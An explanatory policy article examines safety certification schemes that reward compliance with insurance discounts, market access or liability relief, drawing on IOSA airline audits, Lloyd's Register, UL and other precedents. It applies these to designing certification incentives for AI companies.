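# Safety certification schemes that reward compliance with insurance, market access and other commercial benefits

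## What a safety certificate with a commercial benefit is

A safety certification scheme consists of a written safety standard, an audit against that standard, and a certificate for the firms that pass. In some industries the certificate also brings a commercial benefit, something of business value that an uncertified firm cannot get or has to pay more for. Airlines that pass an industry audit called IOSA can join alliances and sell seats on their partners' flights. US nuclear operators need membership of INPO, the industry's safety body, to buy certain insurance from NEIL, an insurer they jointly own. According to law professor Gabriel Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), a law that Connecticut enacted in spring 2026 lets a state department approve up to five private bodies to certify AI companies, and the certificate will help those companies in court without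 fully shielding them.

One example is FORTIFIED, a standard for houses that have to withstand high winds and heavy rain. It is published by IBHS, a US research institute that property insurers fund, and covers details such as sealed seams in the roof deck and the type of nail. An independent evaluator collects photographs and other documents from the builder and sends them to IBHS, which checks them and issues a certificate valid for five years. Homeowners typically need that certificate before they can claim an insurance discount or a grant, according to the Kentucky Department of Insurance's *FORTIFIED Roof Contractor Handbook*. Alabama's benchmark discounts are 20 or 35 percent for a certified roof, depending on the roof's age, and 40 or 50 percent for the highest level, Gold, according to a presentation published by the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2025).

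The insurer is the gatekeeper in this scheme, meaning the party that can withhold the benefit from anyone without a certificate. Without the discount, a homeowner who paid for better nails would get only a better roof. That might be enough for some homeowners, since they live under the roof. Greater safety alone is much less likely to persuade a company whose accidents harm other people.

### Why firms take too little care

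Customers push a firm towards safety mainly when they are at risk themselves. But much of the risk from advanced AI falls on people who neither build nor use the system. In Weil's example, a rogue model attacks a company's computers without directly harming the model's developer or user. The developer's customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent that.

Even buyers who would suffer from an accident often cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one. According to the University of Oxford case study *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping*, an eighteenth-century merchant choosing a ship for his cargo had to examine the vessel himself or trust second-hand reports that might mislead him. An owner who had spent money on a sound hull could not easily prove it was sound, which made it hard to charge for.

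An accident at one firm also damages its competitors. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, call this a "reputation commons" and collect earlier measurements of it. A recall by one drug company took 1 percent off the share prices of a group of fifty rivals. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. In their own data on the US chemical industry, the harm that one firm's accident did to others grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry set up a joint safety programme. The shared loss gives firms a motive to create common rules, but not enough of a motive for each firm to follow them, because a firm that saves money on safety keeps the whole saving and bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

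A court also cannot collect more than a firm has. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes, and the economist Steven Shavell modelled how this affects spending on care in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let *x* be the cost of the care a firm takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that care, and *L* the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. But a firm with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, can lose only *y*. If it is risk-neutral and has to pay for any accident it causes, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, and so spends too little on care.

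Shavell's example is a party with $30,000 in assets that might cause $100,000 of harm. Suppose a precaution costs $500 and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. It prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking, but it reduces the party's own expected loss by only $300. In the model, parties with few enough assets take no care. Weil thinks the largest AI developers are in this position for the worst cases, since the harms could far exceed the companies' liquidation value. For scale, he cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

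A certificate by itself only helps people tell which firms are safe. It doesn't make customers care about harm to strangers or give a firm more assets to pay for the harm it causes. Addressing those problems requires a gatekeeper with its own reason to want safety, and the obvious candidate is whoever pays when things go wrong.

### The insurance terms

An insurer agrees to cover a possible loss in exchange for a payment called the premium. It first underwrites the risk, which means deciding whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions. The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, according to the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the US state insurance regulators' association. The policy limit is the most that the insurer will pay. Liability policies commonly also set an aggregate limit, which caps all covered losses over a period, usually a year,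 according to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Glossary*.

An AI company with $10 million in assets might hold a policy that pays up to $50 million above a $1 million deductible. If a court awards $80 million against the company, the insurer pays $50 million and the company owes the other $30 million. It can pay only $10 million of that, so the victims go without the remaining $20 million. Insurance raises the point at which the company becomes judgment-proof from $10 million to $60 million in damages, but the company still can't cover larger awards in full.

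An exclusion is a clause that removes a named kind of loss from an insurance policy's cover. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has produced three exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a business's general liability policy does not cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, though nobody yet knew how many would put them into policies. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, argued that without exclusions underwriters might "just walk away from the risk". A policy without such a clause may already cover AI losses that the insurer never priced.

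Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else will pay for the loss. Because of it, relying on insurers does not automatically make anyone safer. A deductible helps, because it leaves the policyholder with something to lose. Shavell found that it matters more whether the insurer can observe care and tie the premium, or the payment of claims, to it. An insurer that can cheaply verify whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device will charge a lower premium if it does, so the plant will install it. But insurance weakens the plant's motive to train its operators if the insurer cannot tell how well they are trained. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concluded that compulsory cover also tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot.

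An audit that really measures something like the quality of training lets an insurer set premiums based on care it could not otherwise see. It may also help with adverse selection, the tendency of higher-risk applicants to buy more insurance, by helping the insurer tell applicants apart. A poor audit does neither, and an insurer that relied on it would be giving applicants discounts for completing paperwork.

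Firms may also choose not to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for harm that the party could never have paid for anyway. This gives a poorly capitalised firm a reason to go without cover, so a discount on a policy may not persuade the firms whose carelessness matters most.

### Three kinds of benefit

One kind of commercial benefit is better insurance terms, which range from a discount, as with the Alabama roofs, to being able to get a policy at all. In the early 1920s the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) issued airworthiness certificates to 35 private and commercial aircraft, whose owners needed the certificates to get insurance, as Wernick recounts in *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. Access to insurance can be worth more than a discount, because a discount can't exceed the premium, while an aircraft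 without insurance may be unable to fly commercially.

Another kind of benefit is access to customers or markets, which may be controlled by a business partner, as in the airline alliances, a large buyer or a public authority. Local inspectors and federal agencies in the United States often require a test by UL or another laboratory before they approve a product's use, according to a companion entry in the same encyclopedia. A milder version relies on reputation. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, noted that firms seek voluntary certificates to stand out from competitors and win consumers' trust. This benefit is probably the easiest to forgo because no one in particular withholds it.

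The remaining kind of benefit is relief from regulation or liability. Under the US SAFETY Act, sellers of anti-terrorism equipment such as metal detectors can apply to the Department of Homeland Security for protection from liability. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* describes two levels of protection. At the lower level, the seller is liable only up to the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. At the higher level, the seller can use a defence originally meant for military contractors, which may remove its liability entirely.

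Shavell's model gives some reason to think legal relief would work. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes it less likely to have to pay. The prospect of owing nothing is a stronger incentive, so some firms that could not pay for the whole harm will still take full care. A certificate that counts as proof of proper care offers the same reward to firms that meet its standard. Weil objects that a liability shield replaces a broad incentive to cut risk by any cost-effective means with a narrow one to do whatever earns the shield. The two points are compatible. Firms will aim to meet the standard, so much depends on whether it requires the right things.

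### Between a licence and a pledge

A government licence also involves a standard and a check, but a firm needs the licence to operate legally, while a firm without a certificate loses only the benefit. A certificate can still be compulsory in practice. If the law requires insurance and every insurer requires the certificate, a firm that refuses certification has to leave the business, even though no statute mentions the certificate.

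Pledges fall on the other side. The best-studied is Responsible Care, which the US chemical manufacturers' association created in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices, and all members of the association had to adopt it. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress in an annual report that its chief executive signed. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required no outside check and had never expelled a member for falling short.

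King and Lenox explain why bad performers might be glad to join such a programme. Membership makes companies look alike to outsiders who cannot inspect them, and after an accident a member can point to it as evidence of good intentions. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, but note that antitrust rules often restrict how far an industry association can punish its members. One attraction of an outside gatekeeper is therefore that a single insurer or customer can decide on its own not to deal with an uncertified firm.

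### Ships, boilers and electric light

The older schemes developed around insurers who needed to know what they were insuring. In 1760, customers of Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a society to register ships, now called Lloyd's Register. It published its first book in 1764, and Lloyd's Register records that subscriptions paid for the surveyors. The surveyors graded a ship's hull by letter and its equipment by number, and the best ships were rated "A1".

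Underwriters dominated the society, and shipowners resented this. In 1797 it changed its rules so that a ship built in London could stay in the top class for thirteen years, and an identical ship from another British port for only eight. Owners launched a rival register two years later. Both registers lost money and credibility until they merged in 1834 under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. Subscribers rose from 238 across the two registers to 721. The merged society then published rules for building wooden ships, and the University of Oxford study reports that ships built to them got lower premiums and less frequent inspections. The society issued 271 certificates in 1837 and 1,206 in 1842.

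Boilers came next. In the 1850s, a boiler exploded almost every four days in the United States, according to HSB, the successor of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. In England, a disastrous explosion in 1854 led to the founding of an inspection association in Manchester in 1855, but it offered no insurance. A company founded in 1859 was the first to combine inspection with insurance, and the Hartford company brought the combination to America in 1866. Its founders saw the insurance chiefly as an incentive to inspect. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, from about 1916, put inspection expenses at about half of all premium income. Inspectors had found 178,992 defects in 1915, of which 22,077 were dangerous. Fitch wrote that inspection reduced losses and that skimping on it increased them, though this was based on the trade's own experience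 and not on a comparison with similar uninspected boilers.

Underwriters Laboratories, the best-known safety certifier, grew out of work on electrical safety. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected wiring at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago. With modest support from two regional fire insurers' organisations and $350 of equipment, he opened a laboratory and ran its first test on 24 March 1894, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The laboratory published its first list of approved devices in 1898. In 1901 it became Underwriters Laboratories, chartered to test appliances under contract with their makers and recommend them to insurers. From 1905 it also sent inspectors to the factories to check that products still matched the ones it had tested.

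By about 1916, manufacturers had replaced insurers as the funders of UL's tests, and they still pay for them. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to underwriters with their own capital at stake. He thinks the later arrangement works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the people it could hurt, which gives manufacturers a reason to want strict tests. Weil is arguing for compulsory AI insurance, and this history helps his argument. But his distinction between the two arrangements seems right, and it makes the UL of 1894 a better precedent for AI than the UL of today.

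## How the airline industry's audit works, from application to registry

In a codeshare, an airline sells seats under its own flight number on a plane that another airline flies, so its passengers depend on the other airline's safety. In 1998, Flight 111 of Swissair, a Delta codeshare partner, crashed off Nova Scotia and killed 229 people, 53 of them Americans. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had no authority to inspect foreign aircraft that never entered the country. So in 2000 the Department of Transportation began requiring American airlines to audit their foreign partners themselves, according to *Aviation Safety* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO.

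Six US airlines had 39 of these partnerships in 2000, and by May 2005 eight airlines had 108. From a sample of 149 early audit reports, GAO estimated that 68 percent of the problems found lacked complete documents showing that the partner had fixed them.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, spent two years working with airlines and other experts to develop a common audit. It launched the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in September 2003, and Qatar Airways was the first airline to join the registry. The following July, the FAA (2004) agreed that US airlines could rely on IOSA instead of auditing each partner separately.

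### From application to registration

Any airline with a government operating certificate and at least one eligible aircraft can apply, whether or not it belongs to IATA. IATA's *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024) sets out the procedure. The airline submits a form and a fee, signs an audit agreement and pays IATA the full cost of the audit. It notes which passage of its own manuals covers each standard and audits itself to find the gaps. IATA asks for the manuals and the list of these passages at least three weeks before the audit. The airline may reject one of the proposed auditors without giving a reason.

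IATA (2024) counted 916 standards in December 2024. They cover management, flight operations, dispatch, maintenance, cabin operations, ground handling, cargo and security. Most derive from the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets minimum standards for its member states. Where a requirement draws on both American and European regulations, IATA follows the less strict of the two. *Delving Into IOSA* (Rosenkrans, 2010) reports how IATA's Jim Anderson explained this sort of caution at a US government symposium. He said IATA had to be careful not to set a requirement that many of the world's airlines couldn't meet.

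An audit takes at least 30 auditor-days, for example five people working for six days. The on-site part must take place at the airline's headquarters or operating bases, in a week when it is flying. The auditors read records, interview managers and other staff, and watch certain operations. They check that the airline's manuals require what each standard specifies and that the airline does it in practice. A failure to meet a standard is a "finding", which the airline must fix. A failure to follow one of IOSA's recommended practices is an "observation", which the airline can choose whether to fix.

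One audit firm had seen anything from no findings to more than 200 on a first audit, and Anderson knew of airlines with over 400. Anderson attributed the difference mostly to preparation. US Airways had full-time staff preparing for six to eight months before each audit. Nick Lacey of the audit firm thought preparation was probably the main benefit of the process. He also said many airlines had a preparatory visit but never came back for the audit. If those were mostly weaker airlines, airlines on the registry would look safer than the rest of the industry even if the audit changed nothing.

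The airline and IATA have 45 days after the closing meeting to agree on a plan for correcting the findings, including an analysis of what caused each one. A new applicant then has twelve months from that meeting to carry out the plan. It sends evidence to IATA, which checks it. A single open finding keeps the applicant off the registry. Once all findings are closed, IATA reviews the audit report and adds the airline to the public registry.

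Registration lasts 24 months, but the first period starts at the audit's closing meeting, not when the airline joins the registry. An airline that takes nine months to fix its findings therefore gets only about fifteen months of registration, which gives it a reason to fix them quickly.

### Who audits, and the move to risk-based audits

In the early years, the airline chose its auditor from commercial firms that IATA had accredited. There were eight of these firms in 2010, with about 200 auditors. Under the manual in force since October 2024, only IATA conducts the audits, so an airline can no longer look for a lenient firm. But it still pays for its own audit, and the auditor is now a trade association whose members are airlines.

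Over the same period, IATA also changed the content of the audit. In 2022, it began moving from conventional audits, which covered every standard that applied to the airline, to "risk-based" audits, which depend on the airline's operations and audit history. IATA's *IOSA and the Evolution of Global Aviation Safety Standards* (2024) explains that auditors examine the most critical standards in depth at regular intervals and may look at the less critical ones less often. For example, IATA gave priority to the standards that deal with aircraft running off runways because this was happening more often around the world. Auditors also judge how well an airline's safety systems work in practice, which IATA calls a maturity assessment. Airlines applying for the first time still get a full audit on site.

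IATA carried out 229 risk-based audits in 2025. On average, they found twice as many failures as conventional audits while checking fewer standards, according to IATA (2026). This result is encouraging but has at least two possible explanations. The new audits may concentrate on the standards that airlines fail most often, or they may be more thorough, in which case the old ones probably missed many failures.

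### How an airline loses its registration

The usual test comes at renewal, when IATA removes an airline from the registry if it hasn't closed all its findings by the day its registration expires. IATA can extend the deadline by up to 120 days if it accepts that there are extenuating circumstances. It can also allow a temporary fix for up to 180 days, normally only when the permanent one depends on an outside party such as a regulator or training provider. An airline that misses the deadline can rejoin if it closes its remaining findings within 120 days.

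Between audits, a registered airline must tell IATA within 30 days about any accident, serious incident, regulatory sanction, merger or major financial trouble. IATA can then order an extra audit at the airline's expense, suspend the registration, usually for no more than six months, or end it. The public registry shows when an airline is suspended or undergoing an extra audit. If an airline contests its removal, IATA must wait until a dispute procedure ends, which can go as far as arbitration.

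The public sees little beyond the list and these notes. Each airline owns its audit report and decides who may read it, and outside readers must sign a confidentiality agreement. These restrictions worried the US National Transportation Safety Board after a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, killing 50 people. Colgan was on the IOSA registry. Its audit had found that the airline's system for checking its own operations was ineffective, and Colgan had completed its corrective action plan in September 2007. Rosenkrans reports that the FAA inspector who oversaw Colgan's operations knew about the audit but had no copy, and described its findings as minor. The board's chairman said an effective system might have caught some of the problems with pilots' training records.

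A single crash is weak evidence about the value of IOSA overall, and IATA reports lower accident rates for registered airlines than for others. But Colgan shows that a scheme can identify a relevant weakness, accept the firm's correction and still leave the regulator largely unaware of the weakness. Anyone copying IOSA should consider giving regulators the audit reports automatically.

### The gates and who holds them

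In May 2026 the registry listed 449 airlines, 94 of which were not IATA members. The table shows what airlines gain from registration. In a wet lease, one airline hires a plane and its crew from another.

| Benefit | Gatekeeper | Can an airline get it without IOSA? |
|---|---|---|
| IATA membership | IATA | No, since 2006 |
| Membership of a global alliance | The alliance (Star Alliance, oneworld or SkyTeam) | No, according to IATA |
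| Codeshare with a US airline | The US airline, subject to federal approval | Sometimes, with another audit against ICAO rules |
| Wet-lease and charter work | Whoever hires the aircraft | Unclear; IATA calls IOSA the "established standard" |

The evidence is strongest for codeshares, because airlines have explained publicly how they decide. In 2010, United required IOSA registration from every partner that flew in United's colours. It accepted a different audit, based on ICAO rules, from other partners, some of whose aircraft lacked equipment that IOSA required. The evidence is weakest for wet leases and charters, for which IATA's fact sheet gives no rule or example.

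United also enforced its requirement in 2010, when it suspended its codeshare with Thai Airways because Thai had missed its renewal date, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. United's head of safety, Michael Quiello, said this didn't mean that Thai was unsafe. Civil unrest in Bangkok had prevented the audit, he said, "but the standard is the standard". United gave up some of its own sales by suspending the codeshare, so other partners had good reason to take the rule seriously.

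Some of the pressure to register came from publicity. In October 2010, American Eagle was the only American Airlines codeshare partner not on the IOSA registry, and it was preparing for an audit. One of its vice presidents said the company had thought the audit unnecessary until news stories began questioning the safety of regional airlines.

The FAA's *Codeshare Safety Program Guidelines* (2015) require a foreign airline's home country to have a top FAA rating for safety oversight before a US airline can codeshare with it. The US airline then needs an audit programme that the FAA has accepted, and must arrange an on-site audit of its partner at least every 24 months. It can use an industry audit such as IOSA for this. The US airline's safety director signs a statement that the partner meets ICAO standards, the FAA reviews the audit report, and the Department of Transportation decides whether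 the codeshare is in the public interest.

It is hard to tell how often this process stops an unsafe partnership. Between 2000 and 2004, the department authorised or renewed codeshares 270 times and suspended none over known safety concerns. But the FAA told GAO that airlines sometimes dropped a possible partner because they expected the agency to object, so the process may have had a large effect even with few formal refusals.

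Other regulators use IOSA. The European Union's aviation safety agency draws on it when authorising foreign airlines and accepts it as a way to meet the EU's codeshare rules. China's regulator includes it in its guidance on auditing foreign codeshare partners. In 2023, IATA said that 14 countries included IOSA in their regulations.

### One audit in place of many

The gates make it hard for an airline to stay out of IOSA, but the programme also saves work for airlines that would have been audited anyway. Without it, an airline with ten codeshare partners might receive ten teams of auditors, each with its own checklist, and would have to send out teams of its own. With IOSA, it undergoes one audit and shares the report with its partners.

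By 2023, IATA had conducted or overseen more than 4,000 audits and estimated that sharing the reports had avoided about 15,000 others. The estimate is IATA's own, but airlines' statements make a large reduction in audits plausible. Mark Lennon of British Airways said in 2010 that the company did not want to audit a registered airline again, and in some cases might never need to.

The saving is limited because IATA's rules make a partner that relies on a shared report as responsible as if it had done the audit itself, and require it to keep monitoring the airline afterwards. United, for example, carried out its own audits in the years between IOSA audits. The saving still makes the shared audit attractive to an airline that is already safe and has little to gain from having that confirmed. The gatekeepers also save money, which helps explain why they were willing to adopt a common standard.

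### What is known about insurance

No published insurance premium or coverage term appears to depend on IOSA, even though a safer airline ought to be cheaper to insure. IATA's 2026 fact sheet lists partners and regulators that use the audit but doesn't mention insurers. The one documented link is that IATA's audit agreement has required an airline to hold liability insurance before it can be audited, with cover that extends to IATA and the auditors.

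Some underwriters may well ask about IOSA when they negotiate with individual airlines, but there are reasons to doubt that any standard discount exists. Nick Brown, then in charge of airline underwriting at the insurer Global Aerospace, told the Flight Safety Foundation (2007) that his company gave discounts for certain safety equipment, such as systems that warn pilots of nearby terrain, and made a more subjective judgement of the airline's safety management. However, an airline's cover is so large that several insurers share it, and each sets its price in its own way. Competition in the insurance market also affects the final premium. Brown concluded that it was "difficult or impossible" to say in advance what a safety investment would save.

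He said that safer airlines pay less for insurance over time because their claims records are better. That reward is slow and unreliable for a small airline. Paul Hayes of the data firm Ascend noted that 90 percent of airlines have no loss in any five-year period, so most have clean records whether they are careful or lucky. An audit could help insurers tell careful airlines from lucky ones, and it is a little surprising that they haven't made more visible use of this one.

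An insurance discount might not have influenced many airlines anyway. In a 2006 survey of 51 large airlines, premiums came to about 1.5 percent of revenue. A 5 percent discount would have saved less than a tenth of a percent of revenue, and losing a major codeshare partner could easily cost more.

Insurers have had more influence when they threatened to withhold cover. In the early 1960s, corporate jets crashed often, including on training flights, and some experienced pilots saw no need for more training. Insurers collectively told corporate operators that they would face very high premiums or be refused cover unless they used the new flight simulators. Four decades later, according to Ed Williams, who chaired a Flight Safety Foundation committee, a corporate operator of turbine aircraft was "effectively uninsurable" without simulator training. Insurers also intervened with individual airlines,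 mostly in developing countries. The lead insurer would commission an outside review and could give notice to cancel the policy if the airline ignored the recommendations. But Brown admitted that many of the airlines his company turned down found cover elsewhere, possibly at very high rates.

### The business-aviation standard

Business aviation does have a published insurance benefit. The International Business Aviation Council (IBAC) owns the sector's standard, IS-BAO. An operator buys the documents, sends someone to a workshop and passes an external audit to join a registry. In 2013 the insurer USAIG began returning part of the premium to policyholders that met any of three safety criteria, including IS-BAO registration (AIN, 2013).

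An operator gets back 5 percent of its premium for each of three criteria it meets: registration, simulator training twice a year, and a programme for analysing flight data. It gets the money only after a year without a loss, which should limit moral hazard a little. An operator can therefore meet every requirement of the standard and still receive nothing.

Five percent is well below the 20 to 50 percent that Alabama sets as its benchmark for certified roofs. USAIG also doesn't require IS-BAO. In 2019 it began offering the same 5 percent for full-service membership of a rival body, the Business Aviation Safety Consortium, according to AviationPros' *Business Aviation Safety Consortium Membership Now Accepted as a Safety Management Best-Practice* (2019). USAIG treated both as signs that an operator manages safety well.

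Other claims about insurance are vaguer. IBAC's *Benefits of IS-BAO* says that registration "can lead to" lower premiums and names USAIG and one other insurer, but gives no figures. An underwriter at Starr Aviation told the US business-aviation association, NBAA (2021), that underwriting "really starts with the client's attitude". A certificate may well help an operator make a good impression on underwriters, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of what that is worth.

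### What the scheme relied on

IATA based IOSA mainly on ICAO's rules, which were already in force and which governments were supposed to be applying. Most of the work was turning those rules into wording that an auditor could check. IOSA goes further than ICAO's rules in some areas, such as ground handling, which most countries' regulators did not oversee in 2010.

Regulators from the United States, Europe, Canada and Australia helped to develop the audit, which must have made it easier for them to accept the results. An FAA manager said in 2010 that the agency had a seat on every IATA committee and audited IATA itself. By then the US government had been requiring codeshare audits for a decade, so IOSA offered airlines a cheaper way to meet an existing requirement.

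Most importantly, airlines need one another. No airline flies everywhere, and airline officials told GAO that foreign codeshares had become an important source of revenue. An airline that sells seats on a partner's plane puts its own name on that flight, so it has a reason to care how safe the partner is. It can also refuse to deal with that partner, as United did with Thai, without waiting for a regulator.

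## Choose a market benefit large enough to make firms join

Airlines accept the IOSA audit because losing a codeshare partner would usually cost them more. AI companies have no exact equivalent of the codeshare, so anyone designing a scheme for them has to find another benefit and check that it is large enough to make them join.

A certificate can bring a firm sales that it would otherwise lose, cheaper insurance and fewer separate audits by its customers. To get it, the firm pays an audit fee and the cost of meeting the standard. It also takes a risk, since the auditors may find a fault that delays a product, puts off customers or helps someone who is suing the firm. A firm that cares only about money joins when

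*S + I + D > F + C + R*

Here *S* is the added profit from sales, *I* the saving on insurance and *D* the saving on duplicate audits. *F* is the audit fee, *C* the cost of meeting the standard and *R* the expected cost of what the audit may reveal.

*S* includes only sales that depend on the certificate, so a contract the firm would have won anyway adds nothing to it, however large. *C* includes only work the firm would not have done without the scheme, so it is low for careful firms and high for careless ones. A benefit that barely covers the audit fee will therefore attract mostly firms that already meet the standard, and it won't change their behavior much.

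### A small vendor and a large developer

Suppose a small AI vendor wants to sell to one large customer, and the contract would bring in $600,000 of profit a year. The vendor has a 10 percent chance of winning the contract without a certificate and a 60 percent chance with one, so the certificate adds 50 percent of $600,000, or $300,000 a year, in expected profit. The large developer in the next column already has plenty of customers, and a certificate would add only a few cautious ones. All the figures are invented.

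| Yearly amount (illustrative) | Small vendor | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Added profit from sales (*S*) | $300,000 | $20 million |
| Saving on insurance (*I*) | $10,000 | $2 million |
| Saving on duplicate audits (*D*) | $40,000 | $3 million |
| Total gain | $350,000 | $25 million |
| Audit fee (*F*) | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Cost of meeting the standard (*C*) | $150,000 | $60 million |
| Expected cost of what the audit may reveal (*R*) | $30,000 | $50 million |
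| Total cost | $230,000 | $115 million |
| Net result | $120,000 better off | $90 million worse off |

The vendor joins only because of that one customer. Without the added sales, it would spend $230,000 to gain $50,000. To cover the difference, the certificate has to raise the vendor's chance of winning the contract by at least 30 percentage points. If the customer would accept a completed questionnaire instead, the certificate might raise that chance by only five points, and the vendor would not join.

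The developer does not join, and it would not join even if the audit were free. Its largest costs are the work of meeting the standard and the 5 percent chance that the auditors find something that costs it $1 billion, for example by delaying a new model. It would join only if more than $110 million of its profit depended on the certificate.

Now suppose buyers who bring the developer $500 million of profit a year announce they will deal only with certified companies. If the developer expects a quarter of that business to leave, it has another $125 million at stake and joins. If it expects only a tenth to leave, it has another $50 million at stake and still refuses. So the buyers' threat has to be believable as well as large, which is why United's suspension of Thai Airways mattered to its other partners.

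In practice nobody, including the developer, knows *R* very well. A developer might also join for reasons outside the formula, such as to head off regulation. But the example suggests that a benefit that easily recruits small vendors may have no effect on the companies whose models those vendors use.

### Gates in other industries

Other industries have found gates that firms can't easily avoid. The table compares card payments, oil shipping and US hospitals.

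| Gate | Gatekeeper | What a firm can lose | Way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI data-security standard | Card networks, through merchants' banks | The ability to take card payments | Let a payment company handle the card data |
| Tanker vetting | Each oil company that hires tankers | Charters from that company | Carry oil for less demanding customers |
| Hospital accreditation | The US government, which pays for Medicare | Medicare payments | Pass a government inspection instead |

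A shop that leaks card numbers causes fraud losses for banks and cardholders elsewhere, so the card networks have a direct interest in its security. Their standard, PCI DSS, has twelve requirements. A firm that can't meet one as written may use another method if it shows that the method is equally secure (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, 2025). Few shops can do without card payments, so this is probably the hardest of the three gates to avoid. But commercial pressure to join doesn't make the compliance checks reliable. Independent tests found that some of the scanning tools used in these checks missed known weaknesses, and some firms received certificates with serious problems unresolved.

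Large oil companies inspect tankers before hiring them, and since 1993 they have shared the reports through a programme called SIRE. As with IOSA, one inspection can replace many. SIRE has no pass mark, though, so each company uses the report to make its own decision. The companies have good reason to be careful, because French courts convicted Total over the 1999 spill from the *Erika*, a tanker it had vetted and chartered. But an owner whose ship they reject can look for customers with less strict checks, and the "shadow fleet" of old tankers carrying sanctioned oil shows that such customers exist. Vetting protects the oil companies that use it, but it may push the worst ships towards the customers with the weakest checks.

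Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions. Since it began in 1965, hospitals have been able to satisfy most of these conditions through accreditation by a private body, the Joint Commission, and other approved accreditors now offer the same service. Hospitals can ask for a government inspection instead, but most choose accreditation. Their preference doesn't by itself show that accreditation makes patients safer. The arrangement is useful to scheme designers because the law created the requirement and the certificate is one convenient way to meet it. Hardly any general hospital can afford to turn away Medicare patients, so accreditors did not have to create demand for their certificate.

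AI shares some features with each of these arrangements. A careless AI company can harm strangers, as a careless shop can, but AI companies don't all reach their customers through a single network. Individual buyers can set their own conditions, as oil companies do, but a company that one buyer rejects can sell to another.

### Why RAND expected few AI companies to join

In a study for RAND, a US research organisation, Mitch and colleagues examined how to get leading AI developers to protect their models from theft, misuse and tampering. They compared seven US security regimes (one of their tables lists eight), including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records, defence contractors and payment cards. They also reviewed the literature and, between January and March 2025, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

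They concluded that a working regime needs four elements:

- leadership with enough authority, money and expertise
- clear security requirements
- a way to verify compliance
- a way to enforce it

Their cases show what happens when one is weak. NERC, the electricity industry's own body, ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies did not fully follow it. NERC asked Congress for help and gained the power to penalise companies in 2005. Verification failed in the defence industry, where contractors could originally vouch for their own cybersecurity. Government auditors checked a sample in 2019 and found that basics such as multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, were missing.

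The study then sketches several ways to secure AI companies and rates how likely firms would be to comply with each. A mandatory government regime rates "high". A programme that authorises developers to sell to federal agencies rates "medium", because it reaches only companies that want government business. An industry-run certification scheme rates "medium-low", above only self-regulation.

The rating is "medium-low" because the imagined scheme lacks a strong benefit. AI companies set the standard together, outside auditors check it, and a public registry lists the certified models. A company that stays out risks some damage to its reputation. Mitch and colleagues expect competition at home and fear of foreign rivals to discourage companies from joining, and the scheme to adopt lenient requirements to avoid driving more of them away.

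These ratings are the researchers' judgements about schemes that don't exist. They spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies and found too little public data to say which kind of regime produces the best security. Still, the reasoning fits the joining condition well, and it suggests that industry leadership isn't the main problem. PCI is also industry-led, but card networks can make it very hard for a merchant that ignores it to do business. An industry scheme for AI with a similarly strong gatekeeper would deserve a higher rating.

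### Corporate buyers and cloud marketplaces

Large companies already review the security of software vendors before buying from them. They often send questionnaires or ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor describes how well a vendor protects its customers' data. AI vendors have to pass these reviews to win such customers, but buyers have no agreed test of AI safety to include in them. Even AI developers' own security policies draw on different standards. Mitch and colleagues cite a review of the policies published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which found a mixture of government, industry and international frameworks.

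Insurance has become part of some of these reviews, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They write that smaller AI vendors have bought cover to win contracts with large companies, and that vendors must adopt the safeguards insurers require to get this cover. All three run or advise AIUC, which helps insurers price AI risks and whose AIUC-1 standard is one certificate a vendor could show to a buyer. Their claim is plausible, but they give no figures, so it is hard to say how common the practice is.

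Their account also shows how a large company can avoid the same requirement. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers from copyright claims over its Copilot tools, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises. Such a promise may satisfy a buyer if the company can afford to keep it. A small vendor's promise is worth much less, so the vendor needs an insurer to back it.

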